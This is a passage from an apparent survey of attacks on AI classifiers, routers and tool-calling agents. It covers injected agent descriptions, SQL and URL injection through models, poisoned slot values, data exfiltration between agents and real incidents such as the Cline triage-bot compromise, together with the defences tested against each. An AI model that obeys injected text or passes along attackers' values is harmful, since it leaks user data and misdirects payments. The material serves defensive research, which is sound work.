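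*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends basing the choice on information that the application controls, such as the type of task that the calling program declares or the customer's account tier. The retailer's program can record whether a message came through the complaints form, and no wording in the message can change that record. This advice is untested. The form also doesn't show whether a complaint is simple or complicated, which is the distinction the retailer wanted a router to make.

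The same work warns that if a router learns from its own past decisions, an attacker who sends many queries and sees which model answers may be able to influence the next round of training. This would be a form of the poisoning described earlier, with the router's mistakes serving as the false labels.

### Choosing an agent by its description

Some routers choose between agents, each with its own tools and instructions. The router is often a language model that reads a short description of each agent and picks one to handle the request. Developers like this arrangement because adding an agent requires little more than writing a description. But if outsiders can add agents, they write part of what the router reads, and they can use it to try to attract requests that should go to other agents.

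*Linguistic Firewall* (Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) tested a router that chose among four honest agents and one malicious one. The malicious agent always gave wrong answers, and its description contained an injected instruction. The router, a standard component of the AutoGen framework, ran on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. It chose the malicious agent for 75.3% of questions from the MMLU benchmark and 67.3% of those from BIG-Bench Hard. A random choice would have picked that agent 20% of the time.

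The router in this test was a very small model, and a larger one might have resisted better. The results also depend on the setup. When Alsheich and colleagues varied the models, the length of the prompts and the number of agents in further tests, attacks on the same kind of router succeeded 19–35% of the time. The higher figures show how badly such a router can fail, but they are not typical.

An agent's description can also sway the choice without giving an instruction. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini Pro 106 requests to book plane tickets. The list of agents included two versions of the same ticketing agent with different descriptions. When one description repeated the other's text three times, the models chose the agent with the longer description about 90% of the time. When one description was positive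 and the other negative, they chose the agent with the positive description about 98% of the time.

Since the two versions claimed the same abilities, the models had little besides the wording of the descriptions on which to base a choice. The experiment shows that a flattering description can decide between nearly equal agents, but it does not establish that one would beat a better agent. An open marketplace may well contain many similar agents, however, and the wording could then decide which of them receives a customer's booking and payment details.

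### Routing on test results

Alsheich and colleagues propose a router called ANTAP that never reads the descriptions. Before an agent joins the system, the operator gives it a set of trusted test questions. The agent scores $+1$ for each correct answer and $-1$ for each wrong one, and also $-1$ if it uses a tool without permission. From these results the program calculates a list of numbers, $w_i$, that summarises which kinds of question agent $i$ handles well. When a query arrives, the program turns it into a vector $z$ and chooses

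$$a^* = \arg\max_i \; (w_i \cdot z),$$

the agent whose past successes best match the new query.

An agent's description cannot affect this calculation. ANTAP chose the malicious agent for 0.2% of MMLU questions and 0.4% of BIG-Bench Hard questions. EmbedLLM, another router that relied on learned numbers, also did well, at 5.8% and 0.9%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from leaving out the descriptions rather than from ANTAP's particular method.

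ANTAP depends on the tests the operator runs beforehand. An agent could behave well during testing and badly later, so Alsheich and colleagues also tried agents that misbehaved only when a certain phrase appeared in the query. ANTAP chose these agents for at most 2.4% of the queries containing the phrase, compared with 73–79% for the router that read descriptions. However, half of the test questions contained the phrase, so ANTAP had already recorded the bad behaviour.

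With those questions removed from the tests, the rate stayed below 5% because the malicious agent was also bad at its ordinary job. It answered about 33% of normal questions correctly, while the best honest agent answered 71%. A competent agent with a hidden purpose would not reveal itself through poor answers, so the result may not hold elsewhere. ANTAP also still uses the user's query in its calculation, so the risk that someone will alter the query remains.

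### Checking descriptions before use

Operators who want to keep using descriptions can check them first. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in 2025, lets organisations publish and cryptographically sign an "agent card", a file that lists an agent's name, description and skills. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that a signature shows who published a card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its claims are true.

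To see what real cards contain, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people reviewed them and judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency analysis service, included ordinary marketing claims and a statement that the agent should be the top recommendation for such tasks. The reviewers judged only the text, so these counts don't show how the agents behaved or whether any card had diverted a request.

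Guirao Aguilera and colleagues then asked nine language models to sort the same cards into the three categories. The models had no tools or memory, so they checked the cards in something close to a classifier-only role. A hostile card's author needs only a false verdict of "benign" from such a checker.

| Checking model | Suspicious or malicious cards flagged | Benign cards wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
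| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% |

Only 28 cards were suspicious or malicious, so one card changes the middle column by 3.6 points. The false-alarm rates are more reliable, and they limit how useful a strict checker can be. GPT-5.5 flagged 39 cards, 14 of which were benign. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged every suspicious or malicious card but would also have blocked almost half of the honest agents.

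To test more attacks, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues took 60 benign cards and added ten kinds of manipulation to each. The best model caught 97.0% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals (1.7%). On another 260 cards, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 to include attacks, detection ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% depending on the checking model. An operator would need to measure the detection rate of the particular model it planned to use.

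A short false label can be enough to mislead a router. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a lead model, such as GPT-5.6-Sol or Kimi-K3, assigned work to four other agents, one of which had a harmful goal. The lead model saw a label for each agent, which in some tests gave the agent's model family. When the researchers swapped the family labels without changing the agents, the lead model obtained the harmful agent's response nearly three times as often.

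When another agent contradicted the harmful response, the lead model still acted on the harmful one in 72.0% of cases on average. These lead models also decide whose advice to follow, so the figure does not apply to a router that only makes the initial choice. The effect of the labels is relevant to such a router, because a family name chosen from a fixed list can still be false, even though it leaves no room for an injected instruction. Of the three runtime defences Mao and colleagues tried, hiding the identity labels from the lead model helped most consistently.

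## Experiments on systems that pass extracted values to tools

An attacker who controls a label can only pick from the developer's list. Slots restrict the attacker less because many of their values, such as delivery addresses, are not on any list and come straight from text the attacker may have written.

Slot values can cause harm in three ways:

- The value is valid but wrong. The model returns a real order number that belongs to another customer, or a real address that the customer never gave.
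- The value contains syntax that a database, a command shell or a web browser interprets, so that part of the value runs as a command.
- The value is free text that another model later reads. An injection in that text can then reach a model with more privileges than the one that filled the slot.

Developers can reliably handle unwanted syntax and can often avoid passing free text between models. A valid but wrong value is harder to stop because the error can't be detected from the value alone.

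### Syntax that another program interprets

Programs query most databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program pastes the customer's order number directly into each SQL query, so if the text submitted as the order number contains SQL, the database runs that too. This attack, called SQL injection, is much older than language models, but a model that copies values out of messages can pass the malicious SQL along.

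The usual remedy is a parameterised query. The developer writes the query with a blank in it, and the program sends the value separately, so the database never reads the value as SQL. Escaping has a similar effect because it marks special characters as ordinary text. A format check can also reject any order number that is not five digits long. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) explains that escaping is enough for SQL because the parser that reads it applies a fixed grammar. A language model has no fixed grammar, so developers have no equivalent way to make text harmless to it.

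A parameterised query protects the retailer because the developer wrote the query and the model only supplies a value. Many chatbots let the model write the whole query. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of chatbot on a job-listing website they had built. It used Langchain, a toolkit that prompts a model for a query, runs it, and has the model turn the result into an answer. The chatbot's database account could read and change everything, so the model was the only safeguard.

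The experiments tested seven attacks on GPT-3.5, 30 times each, using one version of a chatbot that could run a single query per question and another that could run several.

| Attack | Success, one query | Success, several queries |
|---|---|---|
| Three direct requests, with no restrictions in the prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Two direct attacks on prompts that banned changing data or reading other users' data | 100% | 100% |
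| Text planted in a job advert to falsify the chatbot's answer | 100% | 60% |
| Text planted in a job advert to change another user's record | Not possible | 100% |

The restrictions in the prompt stopped some simple requests, but not more elaborate ones. Pedro and colleagues also tried the attacks on six other models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Nearly all the attacks worked on every model that could run the chatbot reliably, though most of the models needed simpler wording. GPT-4 was the most resistant, and the planted text that changed a user's record did not work on it.

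Those models are old. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) report that similar techniques failed on the newer models they tested, although they did not try to improve the attacks.

The stronger remedies do not rely on the model. Pedro and colleagues gave the chatbot a read-only database account, which blocked every attack that changed data. They also wrote a program that rewrites each query to cover only the current user's records. This stopped attempts to read other people's data and took about 2 milliseconds per query. Neither measure stopped the planted text from falsifying an answer, because the query was legitimate and the harm came when the model read the result. To counter this, they used another model to check the results, which they consider only a partial remedy because an attacker might manipulate the checker too.

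Later work gives similar advice. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) recommends parameterised queries, read-only access and checks on the model's output. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian add that when the model writes the query's structure, parameterised queries are not enough, and code should also limit which tables and operations the query can use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues see an advantage in having a model write SQL instead of a general programming language, because databases let developers set access rights.

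Access rights don't prevent every harmful query. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that several permitted queries can together reveal something that none would reveal alone. A valid query can also use so much computing power that it slows the database for everyone else.

Web addresses pose a similar problem when a program fetches whatever address the model supplies. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a concert-ticket assistant that could fetch any address from inside the company's server, including administrative pages that outsiders could not reach. They tried four kinds of direct attack on each of seven models, repeating each attack ten times. Llama 3.3 fetched the attacker's address all 40 times, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

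Listing the permitted addresses in the prompt stopped the direct attacks on all seven models. However, an instruction planted in a customer review still succeeded against Llama 3.3 in all ten attempts, up from six in ten before the list was added. The list may not explain the increase, since the researchers also changed the planted text to get around it. They prefer to have the model supply only an event's identifier, which code checks and turns into an address. This replaces an open-ended field with one whose valid values the developer can list.

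### Free text that another model reads

A value that contains no SQL can still be dangerous if a model reads it later. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested an office system in which a lead model gave work to two agents, one that queried a staff database and one that sent emails. The attacker could not read the private table of social security numbers, but could write to the "department name" field of a public table.

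The attacker put an injection in that field and waited for someone with access to the private table to ask an ordinary question. The database agent read the injection, retrieved the private numbers and sent the lead model an instruction to have them emailed to the attacker. Access controls did not prevent this, because the agent was working for a user who was allowed to see the data.

Naik and colleagues ran this test 3,000 times on each of five models, varying the attack, the question and the size of the database. They counted an attack as successful only if the correct private data reached the attacker's address. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4 was vulnerable to at least one attack. The attacker could store the injection in the department field because it accepted text of any length. Limiting the field to a fixed list of department names would have prevented this.

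Jacob and colleagues applied the same idea to whole agents, letting only numbers, true-or-false values and items from fixed lists reach the privileged model. They compared three agents with and without this restriction.

The shopping agent had to find and buy a suitable product in a simulated shop with about 1.2 million items. The attack was an injection in one of the product's reviews that told the agent to leave the page. In the defended version, the privileged model saw summary scores instead of the reviews. The researchers ran each of 500 shopping requests five times. They counted an attack as successful if the agent visited the right product's page but chose something else in at least three of the five runs. They counted only products that the agent had found without an attack.

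In 100 simulated pairings, the scheduling agent exchanged emails with another person to arrange a meeting. The other person tried to obtain private details from the user's calendar, and an attack succeeded if any appeared in the agent's emails. In the defended version, the quarantined model turned the other person's emails into a list of standard time slots.

The bug-fixing agent worked on 180 real bug reports, each with an added instruction to create an unrelated file. An attack succeeded if that file appeared in the agent's proposed fix. In the defended version, the quarantined model read the report and returned a bug type from a fixed list and the numbers of the suspect files and lines. A second model, which had not seen the report, used this output to write three plans. A quarantined judge that had read the report then picked one by its number.

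| Agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The task figures come from runs without an attack. The shopping and scheduling agents completed as many tasks with the restriction as without it, because the privileged model needed only a few scores or time slots. The bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the explanations in bug reports, which often matter to the repair and don't fit into a list of file and line numbers. The method therefore reduces task completion more when more of the useful information is free text.

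The zero attack success rates are not very surprising, because the design gives injected instructions no route to the privileged model. The tests mainly confirm that the researchers built the agents correctly. The tests also used only one attack text per agent, and the threat model excluded misleading values. A false bug report could still send the agent to the wrong file, and a dishonest correspondent could propose times they did not intend to keep. Neither would count as a successful attack, because neither creates the attacker's file or reveals the user's calendar.

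### False scores and the median

False reviews are another example of misleading values. The shopping agent limits their effect by taking the median score, the middle value when all the scores are in order. Suppose four honest reviews of a product score 7, 8, 8 and 9, and an attacker adds one that scores 0. In order, the scores are now 0, 7, 8, 8 and 9, so the median is still 8. The mean falls from 8 to

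$$\frac{0 + 7 + 8 + 8 + 9}{5} = 6.4.$$

The attacker can do more with extra reviews:

| Hostile reviews scoring 0 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.6 |

The median stays within the range of the honest scores as long as honest reviews outnumber hostile ones. Once hostile reviews are in the majority, the attacker can set the median to any score, and the median does worse than the mean. The attacker needs five false reviews to control this product's median but 401 for a product with 400 honest reviews, so new and obscure products are the easiest targets.

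The privileged model also sees the number of reviews, so it can tell when a score is based on very few. But false reviews increase that number, so posting many of them makes the attacker's score look better supported. Limiting who can post, for example to buyers, would make this more expensive. For the median to help, the quarantined model must also score each review separately. If it read them all together, an injection in one review could change the scores of the others.

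### Extracting only the expected fields

Many tools return more data than an agent needs. An agent looking up an email address may receive a whole contact record, with an injection hidden in the comments field. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, propose discarding everything except the expected data. When the agent chooses a tool, a model first specifies the expected data, its format and the limits on its values. After the tool runs, the model extracts the data that fits, and the agent sees only that.

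This does not work when the agent needs a long piece of text, such as an email to summarise, because the injection may be part of that text. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second check. The system shows the tool's output to a model and, if the model tries to use a tool in response, asks it to remove the words that caused the attempt.

The tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. The figures below are averages over tests with no attack and with three kinds of injection.

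| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, extraction only | Attack success, extraction then second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.9% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The averages understate the risk because they include tests with no attack. Leaving those tests out raises every rate by a third. The strongest of the three injections still succeeded 4.5% of the time against gpt-oss-120b with extraction alone.

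The defence also made the agents less useful. When not under attack, Qwen3 completed 83.5% of tasks with no defence, 63.9% with extraction and 45.4% with both steps. The model that does the extracting sometimes discards something the agent needed. That model also reads the hostile text, so this defence offers no guarantee like the one in the design by Jacob and colleagues.

Some attacks still succeed because the malicious value has the format the agent expects. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send a payment to a doctor. The agent looks up the doctor's email address, but the record contains an attacker's address instead. The extraction step accepts it because it is a correctly formatted email address, and the money goes to the attacker. The second check doesn't detect the attack either, because the agent makes no unexpected tool call. Yu and colleagues acknowledge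 this limit and note that AgentDojo mainly tests whether an injection can make an agent use an unauthorised tool. Their low attack rates are therefore weak evidence that the system resists false values in slots.

### Valid values from the wrong source

Checking the format of tool calls does little against such attacks. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) describes a test with six tools, including email and search, in which a tool's output contained a hostile value. The model put that value in its next call 88.2% of the time, although 98.1% of its calls had a valid format. Altering the model's internal activity cut the use of hostile values to 12.4%, but 97.6% of calls still had a valid format. A format check alone would therefore have shown almost no difference between the safer model and the more dangerous one.

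Two studies from November 2026 tested defences against such attacks. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, wrote 144 cases in which the agent uses the correct tool but an attacker tries to change a value, such as the recipient of a payment. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out a call containing the attacker's value.

In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 cases in which someone tries to use outside text they wrote to decide something they have no right to decide. In one, a buyer submits evidence in a dispute to claim a refund of $1,074.99, but the shop's order record allows only $899.99. The attack targeted a structured value like this amount in 52 cases and free text, such as the body of an email, in the other 38.

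The table shows the defences that both studies tested. The results for the 144 cases come from Qwen3.6-27B, and those for the 90 cases are averages over five models. Completed tasks were counted in runs without an attack.

| Defence | Attack success, 144 cases | Tasks completed, 144 cases | Attack success, 90 cases | Tasks completed, 90 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 90.3% | 17.0% | 95.3% |
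| Repeating the user's request | 72.2% | 91.7% | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 69.4% | 92.4% | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| DRIFT, which removes suspected injections and checks calls against a plan | 39.6% | 86.1% | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.7% | 43.8% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

The undefended rates differ so much partly because the user's request in the 90 cases stated which record or procedure should settle the question, so an agent that followed the request closely would ignore the buyer's figure. Another reason is that the attacker could know the user's exact task only in the 144 cases. The model also mattered, as GPT-4o used the attacker's value in 57.6% of the 144 cases, well below the rate for Qwen3.6-27B.

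CaMeL, which checks where each value came from, stopped nearly all the attacks in both studies. It also blocked many legitimate tasks, because agents often need to take values from outside text.

Rules about which tools an agent may use had little effect. With Progent, a defence that writes such rules for each task, 15.4% of attacks in the 90 cases succeeded, compared with 17.0% without it. Zhang and colleagues found that Progent and DRIFT blocked at most 9.7% of the calls that contained an attacker's value. The agent was using the right tool for its task, and the policies often couldn't specify the right value in advance.

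Removing suspicious text worked better, but mainly against commands. DRIFT's removal step alone cut the success rate of commands to the agent from 15.0% to 2.4%. It cut the success rate of false statements about the current situation, such as the size of the authorised refund, only from 18.6% to 12.1%. A false figure in a buyer's message looks much like a true one, so a filter has little basis for removing it.

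Wang and colleagues therefore check the source of each value instead of its wording. Their method, AuthorityFlow, uses the user's request to decide which fields may determine which values. For a bank transfer, for example, the stored payee record might be allowed to set the account number, but a note attached to an earlier transaction would not be. Before a call runs, AuthorityFlow traces each important value back to its source text and allows the call only if that text supports the value and comes from an authorised field.

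AuthorityFlow reduced attack success on Qwen3.6-27B from 93.1% to 9.0%, and the agent completed 82.6% of honest tasks. Without the check on authorised fields, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time, so most of the protection came from knowing the source. But AuthorityFlow relies on a language model to make these judgements, and attack success rose to 24.3% when Llama 3.3 70B made them instead of Qwen3.6-27B. Blocking a bad call also doesn't supply the correct value, and the agent completed only 27.1% of its tasks under attack. Adding a step that proposed a replacement value and checked it again raised that to 58.3%.

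The retailer could apply the same principle in ordinary code by accepting a new delivery address only from text the customer wrote. This works if a forwarded delivery notice arrives as a separate attachment, because the program can record where each piece of text came from. If the customer pastes the notice into the message, the program receives everything as one piece of text and cannot distinguish an address the customer wrote from one in the notice.

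## Reports from systems in use

Attackers have also tried to influence AI classifiers in real products, mostly ones that decide whether an email, program or advert is harmful. They needed only a verdict of "safe" from the model. In most documented cases, the attempt failed or its outcome is unknown. The most serious incident of 2026 involved a bot that was supposed to sort bug reports but could also run commands, so it was not restricted to classification.

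### Spam filters

Spammers were trying to corrupt the training of filters long before companies used language models to classify and route messages. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described groups that reported huge numbers of spam emails to Gmail as "not spam" so that the filter would learn from false labels, an attack called label-flipping poisoning. Every user can submit these reports, and the filter's label decides whether a message reaches the inbox. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but Bursztein gives no figures on whether they changed the filter's decisions.

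Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and keeping a fixed set of trusted examples that a new classifier must label correctly before release.

A phishing campaign in 2026 targeted how filters read each message instead of how they learn. Microsoft (2026) found that the senders had put invisible characters inside words typical of loan scams, which could make a filter miss words that people still read normally. Security researchers had publicized these characters as a way to hide instructions to AI models, but the messages Microsoft examined contained no instructions. They were adversarial examples, meant to make the filter treat a scam as ordinary mail.

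Microsoft counted about 21,000 messages with such characters on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. The campaign peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February, and heavy use of the technique lasted until mid-May. Other layers of Microsoft's protection, such as checks on links and the sender's reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages without having to detect the characters. The system as a whole held up well, though at the peak the remaining messages could still have numbered more than 20,000 a day. The 99% figure does not measure how often the characters misled a text classifier.

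### Phishing emails with hidden text

Sublime Security, which sells email protection, has seen attackers add harmless text to phishing emails. Bertiger and Wescott described two examples for the company in May 2026. A fake cloud-storage notice contained text from a real Adidas newsletter, and a fake health-insurance message contained a passage of fiction. The attackers made both passages practically invisible to people. They apparently hoped an AI filter would label the emails benign and let them through, but Sublime's system flagged both as malicious.

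Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, but neither passage contained an instruction, so both emails are adversarial examples by this report's definitions. The attackers wanted a wrong decision that was still, as Bertiger and Wescott put it, "well within the bounds of its design". They rarely see the kind of injection that makes headlines, which contains an instruction for the model to break its rules. They put it at less than 1% but do not give the total behind the figure.

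A month later, Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, reported emails closer to that kind, which tried to steal passwords and contained text that imitated an AI assistant's own notes about the user's browser. Sublime's system flagged these too. Scholten and Filar think the text was meant to stop a scanner from noticing the phishing link, but they acknowledge that part of it could have been a tracking code or a marker for the phishing page, so we can only infer which label the attacker wanted. In October 2026, Sublime Security reported another injection, this time in an invoice fraud campaign and aimed at AI agents that handle email.

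### Malicious software and adverts

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described a malicious program that someone in the Netherlands had uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files. Its code contained an instruction for any model reading it to report that it had found no malware. The program looked unfinished, and the researchers could only guess why its author had included the instruction. They tried the program on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instruction. Plain override instructions also failed in the experiment on security logs.

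Koi Security found a similar message in a package on npm, a public library from which developers install JavaScript code. The package imitated a popular programming tool and stole passwords and keys from computers that installed it. The message told AI scanners that the code was legitimate. A "safe" verdict from such a scanner could lead a company to allow the package, but Koi does not know whether the message misled any scanner.

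The Hacker News (2025) reported that the package had 18,988 downloads and was still available in December 2025. An automated analysis project had identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but npm had not removed it. Vulnerability databases listed only that version, so developers who installed a later one got no warning. The package stayed available because nobody acted on a correct verdict. That would have happened without the package's message to AI scanners, so the download count is not evidence that the message worked.

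Scammers have also targeted AI systems that review adverts. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a web page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, which could have let the scam run as an advert. The hidden text included the claim that a compliance team had already checked the advert, similar to the forged notes that misled general models in the experiment by Yao and colleagues. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an ad reviewer in use.

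Of the attacker aims that Unit 42 identified, 9.5% were to get past content moderation and 28.6% were to make a model produce irrelevant output. Many of the attempts at irrelevant output were probably jokes or protests against data collection. Unit 42 also found a personal website with hidden text meant to make AI recruiters rate its owner highly, much like the CV in David C's example. There is no sign that the text influenced any recruiter's system.

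### Papers with messages for AI reviewers

In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that researchers had hidden messages in their papers asking AI tools for positive reviews. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* (2025). *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025) puts the total at 17 papers, none of which had yet been formally peer reviewed.

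Journals and conferences generally don't allow reviewers to use AI tools to assess papers, so officially peer review had no classifier to manipulate. Smithsonian Magazine reports that one co-author told Nikkei the message was a countermeasure against "lazy reviewers" who use AI anyway. But a message that asks for praise is poorly suited to catching those reviewers, because its author benefits if the AI obeys it. Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews* reports, citing the journal Nature, that it is unclear how often AI reviewers obey such messages.

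The organisers of NeurIPS 2026, a large machine-learning conference, have since used the same technique to catch reviewers who uploaded papers to a chatbot. They hid messages in the papers that told the model to include certain phrases in its review. The Transmitter describes the method as effective, so hidden text has changed what models write in real reviews. This does not show that hidden text can turn a rejection into an acceptance. Undeserved praise would also be harder to detect than phrases the organisers had chosen, because it looks like any other praise.

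### Why successes are hard to count

Most of these reports have the same selection bias. Sublime found its examples because its product had flagged them, so its reports would show mostly failed attacks even if many others had succeeded. Microsoft's count is better evidence because Microsoft started with every message that contained the unusual characters, then checked how many the other layers had flagged. But the count covers only one technique and one company's email service.

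Most of those who found these attacks also sell defences, so they have a commercial reason to present the threat as serious and their product as able to stop it. Statements that play the threat down are more persuasive from such companies. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reports only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection so far. ReversingLabs quotes the security specialist Steve Wilson, who had seen attackers experiment with injections in email but no evidence that they had become a routine, large-scale technique. Both statements are about prompt injection and do not cover emails padded with harmless text.

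The reports are consistent with the experiments on which methods attackers might prefer. A blunt command failed on both models that Check Point Research tried. The email attackers that Sublime sees mostly add text with no command in it, which filters for injected instructions tend to miss. These reports show what attackers consider worth trying, which is weaker evidence than a measured success rate.

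None of these incidents involved a customer-service assistant that chose the wrong intent or accepted an attacker's slot value. For commercial routers, the evidence comes from researchers' tests. The lack of such incidents is only slightly reassuring, because these errors are easy to miss.

### Triage bots that could do more than sort

Some incidents that seem to show a classifier causing much greater harm involve bots that developers have given far more power than classification needs. These bots work on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Projects there receive bug reports and requests as "issues", and almost anyone can open an issue on a public project. Many projects use AI for "triage", which means sorting issues by type and urgency. A model needs only a short list of labels to do this.

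Cline, an open-source coding assistant, added a triage bot based on Claude in December 2025. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could open an issue, and that the bot would analyse it and could run shell commands. An injection in an issue's title could therefore make the bot run an attacker's code. The bot had only read access to Cline's code, but it shared storage with the process that published new versions. Through that storage, an attacker could reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

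The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and received no reply from Cline's team. He made it public on 9 February in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm credential. On 17 February, someone used the still-active credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent they had not asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

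The attacker probably got in through the triage bot. Cline presents the bot's flaw as the cause. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the publishing process in late January and early February, and called the bot the most obvious way in but could not confirm it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a reconstruction of the incident, concludes that an outsider found Khan's test of the flaw before Khan published it and used it against the bot.

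Google had a similar problem with the triage bot for Gemini CLI, its command-line AI tool. Daelman reported in *PromptPwnd* in late 2025 that the bot had access to secret keys and to a credential that allowed changes to the project's code and issues. Researchers at Aikido Security, which sells tools for finding such flaws, tested a private copy of the project with dummy credentials. An injection in an issue made the model publish those credentials in the issue's text. Google fixed the flaw within four days of Aikido's report, and Daelman describes no attack on the real project.

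Gemini CLI's bot was more restricted than Cline's because it could use only four kinds of command. But one of them edited issues, and the model could put any text in the edit. The model also had access to the keys, so it could leak them in that text. A short list of permitted actions gives little protection if one of them publishes free text and the model can read secrets.

Both bots were used as classifiers but lacked the restrictions of a classifier-only role. The incidents therefore show what can happen without those restrictions, not that the restrictions fail. Cline similarly wrote that its arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", and says that any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and be unable to run commands.

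A triage bot that only classified issues would return a label such as "bug", "question" or "urgent", and ordinary code would attach it to the issue. An attacker could still get a trivial complaint marked "urgent" and waste a developer's time, but could not use the label to publish a new version of the software.

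## How much harm a wrong label or value does once code acts on it

If a classifier wrongly marks a trivial complaint "urgent", it wastes a few minutes of a developer's time. The same mistake would do far more harm if the label also released a payment. The harm depends on what the code allows for each label and value, and the classifier's average accuracy is a poor guide to it.

### The retailer's losses

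Suppose the retailer's prompt tells the model to choose "human agent" whenever a message concerns someone else's order. An attacker tries to get "change delivery address" instead, and 15% of attempts succeed. All the retailer's figures in this section are made-up examples. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 of them will succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.85^{20} \approx 0.96.$$

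Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attack always works on 15% of orders and never on the rest, its chance of success on a given order is still 15% after 20 tries. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, a summary of tests by the US government's AI Safety Institute, reports that repeating attacks raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, three would have been enough to reach 92%, so some attacks probably failed for reasons that repetition didn't change. An attacker who rewrites the message after each failure may do better than one who repeats it.

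Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts to redirect other customers' €80 orders, and on average 150 succeed. The expected loss is 150 × €80 = €12,000. If the code first checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, the model still returns 150 wrong labels, but other customers lose nothing. Without that check, improving the classifier until only 5% of attempts succeed would still leave a loss of €4,000.

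More generally, the expected loss is

$$\sum_y n_y \, p_y \, c_y \, L_y,$$

where $n_y$ is the number of attempts to obtain output $y$, $p_y$ the share that obtain it, $c_y$ the share of those that pass the code's checks, and $L_y$ the average loss when the code acts. Most of the experiments on classifiers measured only $p_y$. Accuracy on honest messages doesn't appear in the formula at all. The table applies it to three of the retailer's labels, with 1,000 attempts at each and the same 15% success rate.

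| Label the attacker obtains | Loss per wrong action | Total loss, no checks | Total loss, ownership check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agent | €4 of staff time | €600 | €600 |
| Cancel order | €10 of handling costs | €1,500 | €0 |
| Change delivery address | €80 order | €12,000 | €0 |

The most expensive label costs 20 times as much as the cheapest, although the model is equally easy to manipulate into choosing either. The ownership check doesn't limit the harm from a wrong "human agent" label, because that action doesn't involve an order.

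### From an embarrassing answer to a missing warning

Money is only one measure of harm. The wrong outputs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe in their study of ten applications differ in who is harmed and whether anyone can repair the damage.

In one of the milder cases, a furniture shop's chatbot uses a separate classifier to block messages that aren't about furniture. The classifier makes one yes-or-no decision per message, so a user can get an unrelated question through by combining it with one about sofas. If the chatbot can only answer questions, the likely result is an embarrassing screenshot, though in health or finance the answer might also break advertising rules. The same wrong "yes" is more serious if the chatbot can also cancel orders, because hostile text could then cause it to cancel one.

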